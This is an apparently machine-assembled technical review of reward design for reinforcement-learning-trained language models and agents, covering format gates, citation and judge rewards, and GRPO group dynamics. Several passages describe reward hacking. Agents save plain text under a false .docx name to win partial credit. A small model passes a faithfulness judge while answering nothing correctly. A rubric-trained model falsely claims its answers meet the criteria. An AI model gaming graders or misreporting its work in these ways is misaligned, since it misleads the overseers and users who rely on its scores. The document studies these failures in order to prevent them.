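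A MuSiQue example shows the opposite fault. The question requires the average income in the home country of a television series' creator. The untrained model identified the creator, Aaron Spelling, but confused him with someone in a distractor and concluded that he was English. It still gave the American figure, which was correct. The trace failed all four checks. It listed documents 7 and 13, while the trained model used 1, 7 and 9, so if those three are the gold documents, its citation F1 is the 0.4 computed above. Its total is 1 + 0.4 + 1 + 0 = 2.4, slightly less than the trace with the wrong answer. GRPO only compares outputs for the same question, but one group can contain rollouts of both kinds, and the sum does not prioritize a correct answer.

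### The gate's arithmetic

Let f be the format reward, and c, a and j the citation, answer and judge rewards. The earlier version divides the weighted sum by the sum of the weights and sets every other reward to 0 when f is 0:

R = f·(1 + c + a + j) / 4

Format is therefore both a gate and a component of the reward. A trace with valid tags and nothing else right scores 0.25, whereas with a purely multiplicative gate it would score 0, the same as a trace with invalid tags.

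Dividing by 4 has almost no effect on training, because GRPO's normalization cancels any constant factor. The cancellation is slightly inexact because the trainer adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, and shrinking the rewards makes that constant relatively larger. This matters only when all the rewards in a group are nearly equal. Some experiments use shorter templates with fewer rewards, which changes the divisor to 3 or 2, but it still cancels because all rollouts in a group share a template.

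The latest version drops the division. It also moves the judge's reward outside the gate, which is a real change:

R = f·(1 + c + a) + j

| Trace | Earlier version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Broken, fails every check | 0 | 0 |
| Broken, passes every check | 0 | 1 |
| Valid, nothing else right | 0.25 | 1 |
| Valid, passes every check, wrong answer and documents | 0.5 | 2 |
| Perfect | 1 | 4 |

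The earlier experiments used groups of four rollouts. Under the full gate, if three are broken and one is valid, the valid one gets an advantage of +1.73 whether it scores 0.25 or 1. The model learns the format quickly from such a group but learns nothing about quality. This is useful at the start, since the untrained 0.5B model produced no valid full traces when Liu and colleagues tested it. In the latest version, the lone valid trace may only tie with a broken one that the judge scores highly.

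When every rollout in a group fails the format check, the full gate sets all their rewards to zero, so the group gives no training signal. If the judge's score is outside the gate, it can still vary between rollouts, but it is then the only training signal and does not push the model towards valid tags. This may explain why, on a template without the document list, the share of valid traces fell from 94% in the earlier version to 0% in the latest for the 0.5B model, and from 98% to 16% for the 3B model. The other changes to the rewards could also be responsible.

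Liu and colleagues initially reported that the format reward reached 1 within 50 updates at every model size and added almost nothing after that. In the latest training figures, however, the format reward after 312 updates was 0.99 for the 7B model, 0.93 for the 3B and 0.86 for the 1.5B. At 0.86, if failures were independent, about 45% of groups of four would still contain at least one trace that fails the format, and the gate would still affect the advantages of the other traces in those groups.

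### What the judge's reward adds at 7B

The 7B model gained in both accuracy and faithfulness. The table gives the latest version's results for the full template. Faithfulness here is the share of traces that the judge passes in a separate overall verdict. This is stricter than the average used in training, so the *Holiday Harmony* trace that earned 0.5 in the table above counts as 0.

| 7B model (exact match / faithfulness, %) | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
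|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.8 / 58.5 | 56.5 / 83.3 | 57.9 / 76.9 |
| SFT | 31.0 / 51.2 | 57.8 / 83.4 | 62.7 / 79.0 |
| GRPO without the judge's reward | 51.5 / 82.0 | 62.5 / 94.8 | 76.5 / 94.7 |
| GRPO with all four rewards | 53.1 / 83.9 | 64.1 / 96.3 | 78.2 / 96.8 |

Liu and colleagues also compared the trained model with three commercial models from 2025: GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The trained model came within a point of the best of them on MuSiQue and beat all three on the other datasets, although on HotpotQA it led only in exact match (64.1 to 63.6) and trailed in F1 (78.9 to 80.2). Some of its advantage probably comes from having learned how answers are worded in these datasets.

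Liu and colleagues argue that the judge's reward helps accuracy as well as faithfulness, because it discourages unsupported reasoning. They base this on the comparison between the last two rows, which they repeated with three shorter templates. The judge's reward raised exact match in all 12 comparisons, by 1.6 to 2.0 points.

The judge's reward accounts for a small part of the improvement. On MuSiQue, exact match rose by 17.3 points with it and 15.7 without it. Each score comes from 1,000 questions and has a standard error of about 1.5 points, although testing both models on the same questions makes the comparison more precise than that. The 12 comparisons also come from only four pairs of trained models, and their gaps differ by less than half a point, which is surprisingly little for separate training runs. Until the runs are repeated, the ablation is decent evidence that the judge's reward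 does not hurt a 7B model's accuracy and weaker evidence that it helps.

Other work supports the same conclusion. *Learning to Reason Faithfully through Step-Level Faithfulness Maximization* (2026) reports 1.6 points more correct answers and 4.7 points fewer hallucinations than earlier methods on the same three datasets. It restricts positive updates to faithful steps instead of adding a judge's score to a sum, so it doesn't directly test CRAFT's reward. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) found that rewarding search agents for faithfulness made them more faithful, with about the same accuracy.

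More surprisingly, CRAFT's faithfulness fell by about two points without its faithfulness reward, while RSAT's collapsed. CRAFT's stricter citation reward may explain part of this difference, but not all of it. With a template of just reasoning and answer, removing the judge leaves only the format and answer rewards, and the 7B model still scored between 82% and 93%. It was already fairly faithful on that template before training, at 77% to 94%, and the task also encourages reading the documents, because the model must combine facts from several of them.

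An answer reward does not always protect the reasoning like this. In *Reason-KE++*, Wu, Ding and colleagues gave models new facts that contradicted what the models had learned. Rewarding only the final answer made those answers more accurate, but just 19% of the intermediate steps were correct.

The template had a larger effect than the judge. When the 7B model gave only an answer, it reached 50.0%, 59.8% and 60.3% exact match on the three datasets. The best template with written reasoning added 3.2, 5.5 and 17.9 percentage points. Faithfulness scores are harder to compare across templates because a trace with fewer fields is subject to fewer checks. Dropping the plan and the document list raised the untrained 7B model's faithfulness score on MuSiQue from 58.5% to 76.5%.

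### The smaller models

In the earlier version, every size improved on HotpotQA with the full template.

| Model | Exact match before and after | Faithfulness before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 1.55 → 24.80 | 1.70 → 5.40 |
| 1.5B | 9.80 → 45.70 | 14.70 → 57.25 |
| 3B | 33.00 → 54.53 | 57.05 → 79.50 |
| 7B | 56.95 → 66.61 | 83.65 → 95.00 |

The 0.5B model learned to answer questions far better than to justify its answers. The judge rejected the reasoning behind at least 78% of its correct answers, even assuming that every faithful trace had a correct answer. Format failures don't explain this, since 99.6% of the model's traces were correctly formatted.

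The latest version reverses much of this picture.

| 0.5B model on HotpotQA | Valid format, earlier | Exact match, earlier | Valid format, latest | Exact match, latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full template | 99.6 | 24.80 | 25.0 | 0.44 |
| No plan | 99.8 | 20.60 | 95.2 | 0.00 |
| Reasoning and answer | 99.8 | 25.95 | 99.1 | 0.00 |
| Answer only | 0.1 | 0.00 | 100.0 | 36.70 |

Liu and colleagues first concluded that small models need a structured trace for stable training. They now recommend the answer-only template for the 0.5B model. Neither recommendation seems safe, because revising the rewards can reverse the result.

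In the latest version, the 0.5B model answers no questions correctly with the templates that omit the plan or include only reasoning and an answer, yet the judge rates 84% to 92% of its traces as faithful. This is the reverse of the earlier failure. The checks test whether the answer follows from the reasoning and whether the documents support the claims, but without a plan to compare against, none tests whether the answer addresses the question. A trace could pass every check by copying a true sentence from a distractor and repeating part of it as the answer.

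The revised rewards encourage that kind of trace. Exact match gives a weak model no credit for a nearly correct answer, so the answer reward is usually 0 for the whole group and doesn't affect the advantages, while the judge's score still varies. The answer-only template has no judge, so once the model reliably follows the format, only the answer reward can vary. If only one rollout is correct, it receives all of the positive advantage. Training the 0.5B model on the reasoning-and-answer template without the judge's reward would test this explanation, but Liu and colleagues report that ablation only at 7B.

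The problem is hard to see in the total reward. At the end of training on the full template, the 0.5B model received 2.40 out of 4, with 0.97 for format, 0.88 from the judge, 0.48 for citations and 0.07 for answers. Its judge reward was higher than those of the 1.5B model (0.78) and the 3B model (0.86). The format reward of 0.97 is also hard to reconcile with the test, where 25% of traces were valid, so even the separate training curves would have been misleading.

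### Comparing the judge with people

CRAFT uses one judge for both the training reward and the faithfulness scores, the same circularity as in RSAT. The judge in the earlier version was Qwen3-Max. Liu and colleagues rescored traces with a second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and concluded that using one judge for both purposes had not biased their findings. The latest version uses a smaller judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and compares its judgments with people's.

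Two annotators applied the four checks to 500 MuSiQue traces from the trained 7B model. The judge's verdicts matched theirs 93% of the time on average, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.78. The model had trained against this judge, so if it had learned ways to fool it, some traces should pass the judge but fail with the annotators. Each check produced about 20 such traces on average. This result is reassuring, and RSAT has weaker evidence on this point.

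However, high agreement is easier to reach when most traces pass. The judge passed about one in five of the traces that the annotators failed on a given check. Of the four checks, it did worst on the one for documents outside the list, where it passed 29% of such traces. Liu and colleagues call this check the most prone to ambiguity, but it mostly involves comparing two sets of numbers. If the reasoning cites documents in a fixed style, a short program could do the check exactly, with very little compute.

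Averaging the checks also led to a mistake in the earlier version. Among the 1.5B model's correct answers, the pass rates on the four checks were 77%, 69%, 70% and 61%. Liu and colleagues treated the average, 69.3%, as the share of correct answers with fully faithful reasoning. But fully faithful reasoning must pass every check, so that share cannot exceed the lowest rate, 61%.

The annotators saw no traces from the 0.5B model. That model's traces with wrong answers but high faithfulness scores would be a harder test of the judge, because people could tell whether the reasoning follows the documents but misses the question, or whether the judge accepts reasoning it should reject.

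## RAG-RL and CAS: format paid as one more reward

CRAFT's full gate sets every other reward to zero when the format fails. Many composite rewards instead add or subtract points for format. Huang, Madala and colleagues published an early example, *RAG-RL*, in March 2025. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from documents that a search system has found.

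The model writes its reasoning between tags, then an answer field with a final answer and the titles of the supporting passages. The reward is

R = 5·(exact match) + 5·recall − 2·(number of wrong citations) + format

Recall is the share of gold passages that the model cites. The format term is a bonus b if the tags and headings are in place and a penalty −p if not. The penalty also applies to outputs with excessive text or more than 20% raw Unicode, a rule that Huang and colleagues found particularly helpful for stable training. The paper doesn't give values for b and p, but only their sum matters under GRPO.

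### What a citation is worth

In a question with two gold passages, each correct citation adds 2.5 points and each wrong one subtracts 2. Citing a passage therefore raises the expected reward if the chance that it is gold exceeds 44%. With four gold passages, a correct citation adds only 1.25 points and the threshold rises to 62%, so the reward discourages uncertain citations most on the questions that need the most evidence.

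The deduction for wrong citations is not capped. A model that lists all 20 passages for a two-passage question gets full recall but 18 wrong citations, for a citation score of −31, which far outweighs the 5 points for a right answer. One such output in a group would shrink the differences between the others, much as one broken output did in RSAT.

Negative scores can also give a model a reason to break the format. Suppose the scorer can't find any citations in a malformed output. That output scores −p, while a well-formed output with a wrong answer and three wrong citations scores b − 6, so the malformed output scores higher whenever b + p is less than 6. Zeroing the other rewards for malformed outputs, as CRAFT does, wouldn't fix this, because zero is still better than a negative score. In practice, a model can avoid negative citation scores more easily by citing nothing in a well-formed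 output, which scores b.

### How much came from format alone

Training improved citations more than answers. On HotpotQA, with distractors present, citation F1 rose from 36.5 to 81.3 and answer F1 from 60.7 to 75.0. On MuSiQue, citation F1 rose from 25.4 to 69.3 and answer F1 from 25.9 to 55.1. These results come from the best training mix, in which half the questions had almost no distractors and the other half had all of them. Citation rewards rose much faster with this mix than when every question had all its distractors. Huang and colleagues infer that the easy questions teach the model how to cite and that the hard ones then refine the skill.

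They also trained models on the format reward alone, to measure how much of the improvement came only from tidier output. The table gives F1 scores on MuSiQue for the same training mix, with fewer training questions.

| Test setting | Training | Answer F1 | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold passages and distractors | None | 25.9 | 25.4 |
| Gold passages and distractors | Format reward only | 41.3 | 42.2 |
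| Gold passages and distractors | All rewards | 47.2 | 64.5 |
| Gold passages only | None | 41.2 | 58.2 |
| Gold passages only | Format reward only | 58.0 | 57.2 |
| Gold passages only | All rewards | 65.1 | 81.5 |

The format reward produced about 70% of the improvement in answers, although it never checked whether an answer was correct. The untrained model could probably answer many of these questions already, but not reliably in a form that the scorer could read. Huang and colleagues report that the untrained model, given 32 attempts, does about as well as a model trained in the ordinary way.

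Citations depended much more on having their own reward. Format training gave less than half of the improvement with distractors and none with only gold passages. When all the passages are gold, a model gets a perfect citation score by listing every passage in the prompt, so a score of 57 means it left some out or got their titles wrong. Training with the citation reward made its lists more complete.

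Differences of a few points call for caution. The format-only model scored 50.6 for answers in the gold-only setting when every training question had the full set of distractors, and 58.0 when trained on the mix, though neither run rewarded answers. Either the mix of questions affects answers indirectly, or separate runs can differ by that much. Huang and colleagues attribute gains of 3 to 8 points in joint F1, which combines answers and citations, to their training mixes.

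Because the reward is a sum, a model can also earn the citation points without the answer points. Huang and colleagues looked separately at the HotpotQA questions that the untrained model could not answer. After training, the model usually cited the right passages for these questions (citation F1 of 76.5) but still got most of the answers wrong (answer F1 of 20.4).

### CAS: a format term that depends on the answer

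In *CAS*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2026) trained search agents, which can query a search engine several times before answering. They focused on conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting thresholds with a controlled error rate, and used it to decide how many documents the agent sees and which low-confidence rollouts count for less in training. CAS has no citation reward, but unusually, its format term depends on whether the answer is right.

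Let a be 1 for a right answer, v be 1 if the whole output follows the required format, and t be 1 if it at least contains an answer tag. Each is otherwise 0. The reward is

R = a + 0.2·[−a(1 − v) + (1 − a)(v + ½·t(1 − v))]

A right answer in bad format loses 0.2, which Zhu and colleagues say prevents reward hacking. A wrong answer gets 0.2 for good format or 0.1 for an answer tag alone, which is meant to guide the model towards the format while its answers are still wrong.

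The table compares the two designs, leaving out RAG-RL's citation reward. Its third column assumes b and p are both 1. A correct answer in an invalid format gets credit only if the scorer can still find the answer.

| Output | RAG-RL | RAG-RL if b = p = 1 | CAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, valid format | 5 + b | 6 | 1 |
| Right answer, invalid format | 5 − p | 4 | 0.8 |
| Wrong answer, valid format | b | 1 | 0.2 |
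| Wrong answer, invalid format, answer tag present | −p | −1 | 0.1 |
| Invalid format, no answer tag | −p | −1 | 0 |

The CAS formula is almost an ordinary weighted sum, although it looks conditional. Every value in the last column equals 0.8·a + 0.2·v, except the 0.1 for a lone answer tag. Good format therefore adds 0.2 whether the answer is right or wrong. To reward format only when the answer is right, a designer would have to set the third value to 0.

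Zhu and colleagues didn't test the effect of the format term. Their 3B model averaged 40.1% exact match over seven datasets, against 33.6% for Search-R1, the earlier method they built on. Removing either of the two conformal components lowered the score by less than two points, which leaves much of the gain unexplained. The format term may have contributed, but it was present in all of these ablations.

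### When form alone pays

A wrong answer in valid format always gets some reward in CAS, but whether training reinforces it depends on the rest of the group. Zhu and colleagues sampled five rollouts per question. Suppose all five are wrong, two are valid and three have neither valid format nor an answer tag. The valid ones score 0.2 and get an advantage of +1.22, while the others get −0.82. The size of the format reward doesn't affect these advantages, because no other reward varies within the group.

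If one of the two valid outputs has the right answer, it scores 1 and gets an advantage of +1.96. The other, well-formed but wrong, still scores 0.2. That is now below the group's mean of 0.24, so its advantage is −0.10 and training no longer reinforces it.

Correct format alone therefore helps a rollout mainly in groups with no right answers, and how common those groups are depends on the model. If each rollout has a 1% chance of being right, about 95% of groups of five contain no right answer. At 10% the figure is 59%, and at 30% it is 17%. Learning the format therefore takes up most of a weak model's early training but little of a capable model's.

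Eventually every output is correctly formatted. If the answers are all still wrong, each output scores 0.2, so every advantage is zero and the model stops learning. The average reward has risen from 0 to 0.2 even though no answer is correct.

### Should a well-formed wrong answer earn anything?

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, calls this outcome a cold-start failure. The model earns the format reward while its answers stay wrong, so the total reward rises as if the model were learning. Verma gives no run statistics, but says this failure is behind the most common complaint in community threads, where users report a format reward of 1.0 and an accuracy of exactly zero and ask whether they have found a bug. Verma says they have not, because the incentive is working as written.

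The proposed fix is to multiply the format and correctness rewards instead of adding them, so that a well-formed wrong answer scores about the same as a malformed one. In the table above, the first row would keep its full reward and the others would drop to zero.

This stops the reward curve from overstating progress, but it wouldn't have helped the model solve the problems. Under GRPO, the easy points stop affecting learning once every rollout earns them. Learning then halts because there are no right answers to reinforce, whereas in Verma's account the model takes the easy points and stops there. Multiplication leaves such a model with a reward of zero from the first step. Verma reports a similar run elsewhere in the book, in which the task was too hard for the model and the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps.

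A separate format reward also makes sense when correct answers are rare. Suppose 1% of a model's outputs are correct and 10% have valid format, independently. If the reward multiplies correctness by format, only one output in a thousand receives any reward, and about 0.8% of groups of eight contain such an output. If a format reward first trains the model to make every output valid, and accuracy stays at 1%, about 7.7% of groups contain one. The model then gets nearly ten times as many chances to learn from a correct answer.

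Verma accepts this argument in a later chapter on tasks with many steps, such as filling in web forms. Verma advises rewarding valid tool calls even when the task fails, and writes that a hard gate on success is right once the model sometimes succeeds but "wrong at cold start". This advice seems to apply to the earlier chapter's math tasks too, because a math answer that no program can extract is as useless for training as a tool call that doesn't run.

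A format reward could still make correct answers rarer by pushing the model toward short, confident templates. In RAG-RL's format-only runs, answers improved, which is evidence against this, at least for a 7B model that could already answer some of the questions. A weaker model might react differently, but starting with SFT, as RSAT does, avoids the question.

A small format reward looks safer than Verma's first remedy. The two designs differ most when right answers are rare, and in that case adding a format reward at least teaches the model to produce outputs that can be scored. The engineer still needs to plot accuracy separately and switch to easier questions if it doesn't improve. Verma's worry is more serious for secondary rewards that keep varying after the model has learned the format, like those in the search agent discussed later.

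### Other sums from 2025

Several groups combined answer, citation and format rewards in 2025, with very different constants. Sim, Pala and colleagues describe Ground-GRPO in *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (2025). Each correct statement earns 0.5, and its citation adds 0.5 if an NLI model classifies the statement as supported by the cited documents, or subtracts 0.5 if not. Correct format earns 1, and using each of the four required tags exactly once earns up to 1 more.

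Sim and colleagues write the total reward as a sum, but it includes a gate, because an output in the wrong format keeps only its points for tags. Even so, a completely wrong answer in the correct format scores 2, while a perfect answer with one statement scores 3. The method still improved groundedness. Trust-Score, which averages measures of correctness, appropriate refusals and citation quality, rose by an average of 11.5 points in reasoning models and 7.0 in instruction-tuned ones. These gains also reflect a second training stage that rewarded refusing unanswerable questions.

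ARENA, the method in *Effective and Transparent RAG* (Ren, Xu and colleagues, 2025), gives an output 1 point for format, 1 for an exact answer, and 1, 0.5 or 0 for its choice of passages. If all three are perfect, it adds a bonus of 10. Ren and colleagues set every weight to 1, but with the bonus a perfect output scores 13 and any other at most 2.5.

Under GRPO, this bonus comes close to satisfying both sides of the argument about form. If three outputs score 2.5 (right answer, half-right passages), 1 (format only) and 0, their advantages are +1.30, −0.16 and −1.14, so the model learns from partial success. Adding a perfect output to the group lowers the 2.5 output's advantage to −0.31. The small rewards therefore guide the model until it produces a complete answer, after which a right answer with incomplete evidence is penalized.

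Exact match rose from 48.4% to 62.8% on HotpotQA and from 25.2% to 40.0% on MuSiQue. Training the same model with only format and accuracy rewards gave 53.4% and 33.2%. But that run also used a simpler output format and lacked ARENA's change to the penalty for drifting from the reference model, so we can't tell from it how much the bonus contributed.

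## Agents that must deliver files: training with and without the gate

The systems described so far output text, and their format failures are usually missing tags or brackets. An agent that prepares spreadsheets and reports has to deliver files, and a file can be unusable even when its text reads well. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an exploit of this kind and, unlike the studies above, compares training with and without a format gate.

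The agents are small and keep learning after deployment, as a user's tasks arrive one by one. The training tasks cover AI research and general office work. In one office task, the agent reads a company's retention spreadsheets, runs analysis scripts and delivers a formatted workbook. A larger model, Gemma4-31B-IT, plays the user. It grades the delivered work against a hidden rubric, a list of criteria written for that task, and returns a score between 0 and 1 with a written comment. The median office task has ten criteria.

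### Plain text under a .docx name

A .docx file is a compressed archive with a fixed internal structure. An agent can avoid building one by saving Markdown text under a name that ends in .docx. Word can't open the result, but a grader that receives only the text may still give partial credit. Tan and colleagues report that models exploit this shortcut more as training goes on.

An agent can earn more reward by saving plain text under a false file name than by trying to build a proper document. Suppose an attempt at a proper document succeeds 60% of the time and then scores 0.7, while a failed attempt leaves no file and scores 0. The average score is 0.42, so training favors the plain text if it always scores 0.5.

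The gate removes that option. Before grading, a program checks that the required files exist and have valid formats. It multiplies the rubric score by 1 if they do and by 0 if they don't, which is the R = f·Q form described earlier.

The shortcut now earns 0, and the honest attempt still averages 0.42. Rubric scores are never negative, so a valid file cannot score below a broken one, as it could in RAG-RL. But a valid file that meets none of the criteria also scores 0, so the agent earns nothing for a valid format alone.

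Tan and colleagues cite *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on its own models, as a precedent. Xiaomi's code also checks the format of deliverables, but the report describes these checks as yes-or-no items within the rubric. Xiaomi sets the whole reward to zero when a grader confirms that an agent has hacked the task.

### The run that collapsed

Tan and colleagues compared training with and without the gate on the office tasks, using a small model, Gemma4-E4B-IT. They trained it with REINFORCE++, which like GRPO has no critic, but they sampled only one attempt at each task. Without the gate, the training reward collapsed after step 40, and the model's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens, rose sharply. With the gate, entropy stayed stable and the reward kept rising. If the office runs used about 16 tasks per step, as the research runs did, step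 40 came about a third of the way through the 2,000 office tasks.

The collapse is a strange symptom of reward hacking, because a model that exploits a lenient grader should score higher with that grader, at least for a while, yet the ungated reward fell. The rise in entropy suggests that the model's choices became more random, until its outputs were too poor even for a grader that accepts plain text. Perhaps the shortcut caused this, because the model no longer had to practice the tool calls that build real files. The run may also have been unstable for some other reason. A plot of the share of invalid files over time would help separate these explanations, but the figure shows only reward and entropy.

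One figure for one model can show that training with this gate is workable and that training without it can fail badly, but not how often either happens. Tan and colleagues repeated their training method with the tasks in a different order, but report no repeat of the gate comparison. A second pair of runs would be very informative, since a collapse like this can depend on the random seed.

A rising training reward also doesn't guarantee a better agent. In the main results, which include the gate, the same model trained with REINFORCE++ on the office tasks averaged 0.44 points out of 100 below an untrained copy over the whole stream. The gate may have kept training stable, but the user got slightly worse work while the agent was learning. After training, the model scored 44.5 on 200 held-out tasks, against 40.2 for the untrained copy.

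### Groups with no valid output

These runs used REINFORCE++ with one attempt per task, so they had no groups of rollouts that could all fail together. In GRPO, which does use groups, such failures are the main drawback of a hard gate, because a group with equal rewards provides no learning signal. Scoring failures at −1 instead of 0 doesn't change this.

If each rollout is valid independently with probability p (the pass rate), a group of eight has no valid output with probability (1 − p)⁸.

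| Pass rate | No valid output | Exactly one | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92.3% | 7.5% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 43.0% | 38.3% | 18.7% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 3.1% | 96.5% |

The last column matters as much as the first because the model can learn to prefer better content only when a group has at least two valid outputs to compare. As in CRAFT, the model learns only the format from a group with one valid output. At a pass rate of 10%, fewer than one group in five has two or more valid outputs.

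Pass rates also vary across real tasks, which makes the problem worse. If half the tasks have a pass rate of 20% and the other half 0%, the average is still 10%, but 58% of groups of 8 have no valid output. Larger groups help where the pass rate is low but positive. At 10%, a group of 16 has no valid output 19% of the time and a group of 32 only 3%, but these groups require two and four times as many rollouts as a group of 8.

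With a right-or-wrong reward, a group of attempts is useless for training if all of them succeed or all of them fail. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) gives the probability of this as pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ, where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and G is the group size. With a gated rubric score, a group in which every file fails the gate is still useless, but if all eight files are valid, their rubric scores can still differ, so a high pass rate does no harm.

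An engineer could easily miss the empty groups, because loss and accuracy curves can look stable while the updates have stopped doing anything (*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, 2026). *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that the share of problems on which every rollout was wrong had a strong negative correlation with performance across training checkpoints (r = −0.86). This is weaker evidence of harm than it looks, because a worse model naturally has more problems it never solves.

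Several methods try to reduce the wasted compute. *EP-GRPO* (2026) lists methods that resample groups with equal rewards, predict which questions will be uninformative and skip them, or construct an advantage from other signals, such as the entropy of individual tokens. Xiaomi filters out groups in which every rollout passes or every rollout fails. But resampling takes a lot of compute when almost everything fails, and as *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* notes, no way of choosing questions can produce a gradient on one the model never gets right. If rollouts fail because of their format, raising the pass rate before the gate is applied is a more direct solution. Raising it from 10% to 50% cuts the share of empty groups from 43% to 0.4%. RSAT and two projects that train models to state how confident they are use SFT to raise the pass rate first.

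### Penalties that didn't work, and two that stayed

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) train a model to follow each sentence with a confidence score between 0 and 1, with both in designated tags. The main reward measures how closely the stated confidence matches the model's actual confidence, which they estimate by sampling the model repeatedly and checking how consistently it says the same thing.

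The total reward is a weighted sum without a gate. The confidence match has a weight of 12, and answer accuracy and agreement between confidence and accuracy each have a weight of 1. Two format rewards each have a weight of 3. The strict one is +1 for a perfectly formatted output and −1 for any other, and the soft one subtracts up to 1 depending on the violations. Format alone can therefore change the total by up to 9 points. The soft reward partly avoids the problem of empty groups, since eight malformed outputs with different violations still get different rewards.

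Both format rewards stayed in the final version, but Liu and colleagues abandoned two other penalties. One, used in early runs without SFT, subtracted 1 for answers of the wrong length. (As printed, the rule penalizes answers that do not exceed the maximum length, presumably an error.) This penalty failed at every weight they tried, and they switched to teaching the output format by SFT before reinforcement learning.

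The other abandoned penalty was for gibberish, which under standard reinforcement learning often followed a tag the model had left unclosed. The penalty subtracted 1 when more than a set number of words came after the unclosed tag. Thresholds of 5, 10 and 20 words and weights of up to 5 all failed. Liu and colleagues say the gibberish became rare with their final method, which amplifies the advantage of well-calibrated outputs when the model also judges its own calibration correctly.

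They tested the two format rewards by removing each from early runs with Llama 3.1 8B, before they adopted SFT. On a scale where constant or random confidence scores 0.5 and a perfect match scores 1, training with the full reward gave 0.65. Removing the strict reward gave 0.48 and removing the soft one gave 0.55, both below the untrained model's 0.60. Lowering both weights from 3 to 1 gave 0.49. Without the format rewards, few outputs contained a confidence score the program could read, so the exact figures mean little. The malformed outputs are clearer evidence and support Tan and colleagues' finding that training can go wrong when nothing protects the format.

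A program made the SFT examples by splitting the model's own answers into sentences and adding the tags and the estimated confidence, so no stronger model was needed to write them. With about 1,800 such examples, Qwen3-8B's final score, averaged over ten tasks, rose from about 0.69 to 0.83, while Llama 3.1 8B's rose only from about 0.8 to 0.84. Format may not explain the whole gain, because the examples covered all ten test tasks, while reinforcement learning used only one. SFT therefore also gave the models practice on the other nine.

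### A penalty of −1 for malformed claims

In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) train a model to give long answers with fewer false statements. The model reasons first, then breaks its answer into separate claims, each with a confidence score. They also begin with SFT, on about 3,000 examples, and discard malformed outputs when building the set. After SFT alone, the model still often broke the required structure, so they added a GRPO stage to enforce it.

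The reward in that stage adds three scores from a language-model judge: whether the answer is relevant, what share of the claims can be verified, and what share match the reasoning. Each score lies between 0 and 1, and a malformed output gets −1 instead of the sum. The formula in Liu and Wang's appendix reverses these conditions, giving the sum to malformed outputs and −1 to all others, which would train the model to break the format. This is almost certainly a printing error, because the surrounding text calls the format a hard constraint and a similar formula in the main text has the conditions in the right order.

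The formula in the main text is for a later stage that rewards true claims. A true claim adds 0.4, a false one subtracts 0.6, and an output that fails the checks gets −1. A well-formed answer can score lower than that. One with two claims, both false, scores −1.2, and one with ten claims, four of them true, scores −2. As in RAG-RL, negative scores can therefore make it worthwhile to break the format, though writing fewer claims is probably an easier way to avoid a low score. Accuracy rose slightly in this stage, from 64.7% to 65.9% on biographies, so there is no sign that the model learned to fail the checks on purpose. But the test wouldn't show this clearly, because Liu and Wang regenerated malformed outputs up to three times and dropped the questions that still failed.

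### A valid file can still be worthless

The format gate ensures only that the file opens, and everything else depends on the grader. A blank Word document passes the gate. The original exploit also passes with one more step, in which the agent uses a few lines of code to put the same Markdown text, with its asterisks and number signs, into a genuine .docx file.

*Agent-R$^2$* (2026) trains a similar agent whose judge receives documents and slides as rendered pages, and spreadsheets as page images along with recalculated values and formulas. This helps the judge detect layout problems such as stray formatting symbols or a broken table. Text saved with a false .docx extension would probably not render at all.

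The gate can also cover more than format. In their later stage, Liu and Wang close it unless the judge's scores for relevance, verifiability and consistency with the reasoning all exceed 0.7. This rules out some perfectly structured but worthless outputs, but it also lowers the pass rate. They sample only four rollouts per question, so at a pass rate of 10%, about 66% of groups would have no rollout that passes. Correctness gates, discussed later, can have the same problem.

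Content graders also have weaknesses. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model trained on rubric scores increasingly asserted that its answers met the criteria, even when the requested derivation or explanation was missing. After 600 steps, all eight answers received full marks in 41.2% of groups. The model could learn nothing from the rubric scores in those groups, just as when every output fails a gate.

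Even a grader that applies the rubric correctly may reward the wrong thing. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used strong models as judges to compare a trained model's answers with those of the model it started from. The trained model's answers won when the judges used the rubric and lost when they judged overall quality without it. The rubric gave credit for covering every point but did less to penalize padding, irrelevance and factual errors. Xiaomi looks for such gaps before training by writing fake solutions that appear correct and checking whether the rubric accepts them.

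## A search agent whose reward rose while its answers got worse

A reward can go wrong even when a program computes every part of it. Verma trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, and rewarded it for right answers and good search habits. The training reward rose, but the agent answered fewer questions correctly when tested on ones not used in training.

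At first Verma rewarded only correctness. Progress stopped around step 2,000, with the agent still behind Search-R1, a published agent with 3 billion parameters. Replacing the right-or-wrong score with F1 helped somewhat, but the model still answered from memory when it should have searched, or searched and ignored what it found. An agent that guesses from memory can match a careful one on a test, but it will fail on facts it never memorized. Verma therefore added rewards for the agent's behavior.

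### The five components

The new reward was a weighted sum:

R = F1 + w₁·grounding − w₂·cost − w₃·redundancy − w₄·action penalty

| Component | What the program measures | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | Words shared by the answer and the reference | Wrong answers |
| Grounding | Words shared by the answer and the retrieved passages | Answering from memory |
| Cost | Number of searches or turns | Excessive searching |
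| Redundancy | Similarity between the agent's queries | Repeating a search |
| Action penalty | Malformed tool calls and parsing errors | Broken syntax |

The published formula gives no numerical values for the four weights. The training software passed the reward function only the transcript and the reference answer, so the function had to extract the queries and passages from the transcript before scoring them.

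These measures are rough. The grounding measure checks only that the answer's words occur in a passage, and a passage can contain those words without answering the question. The redundancy term can also penalize an agent for sensibly rewording a query that failed.

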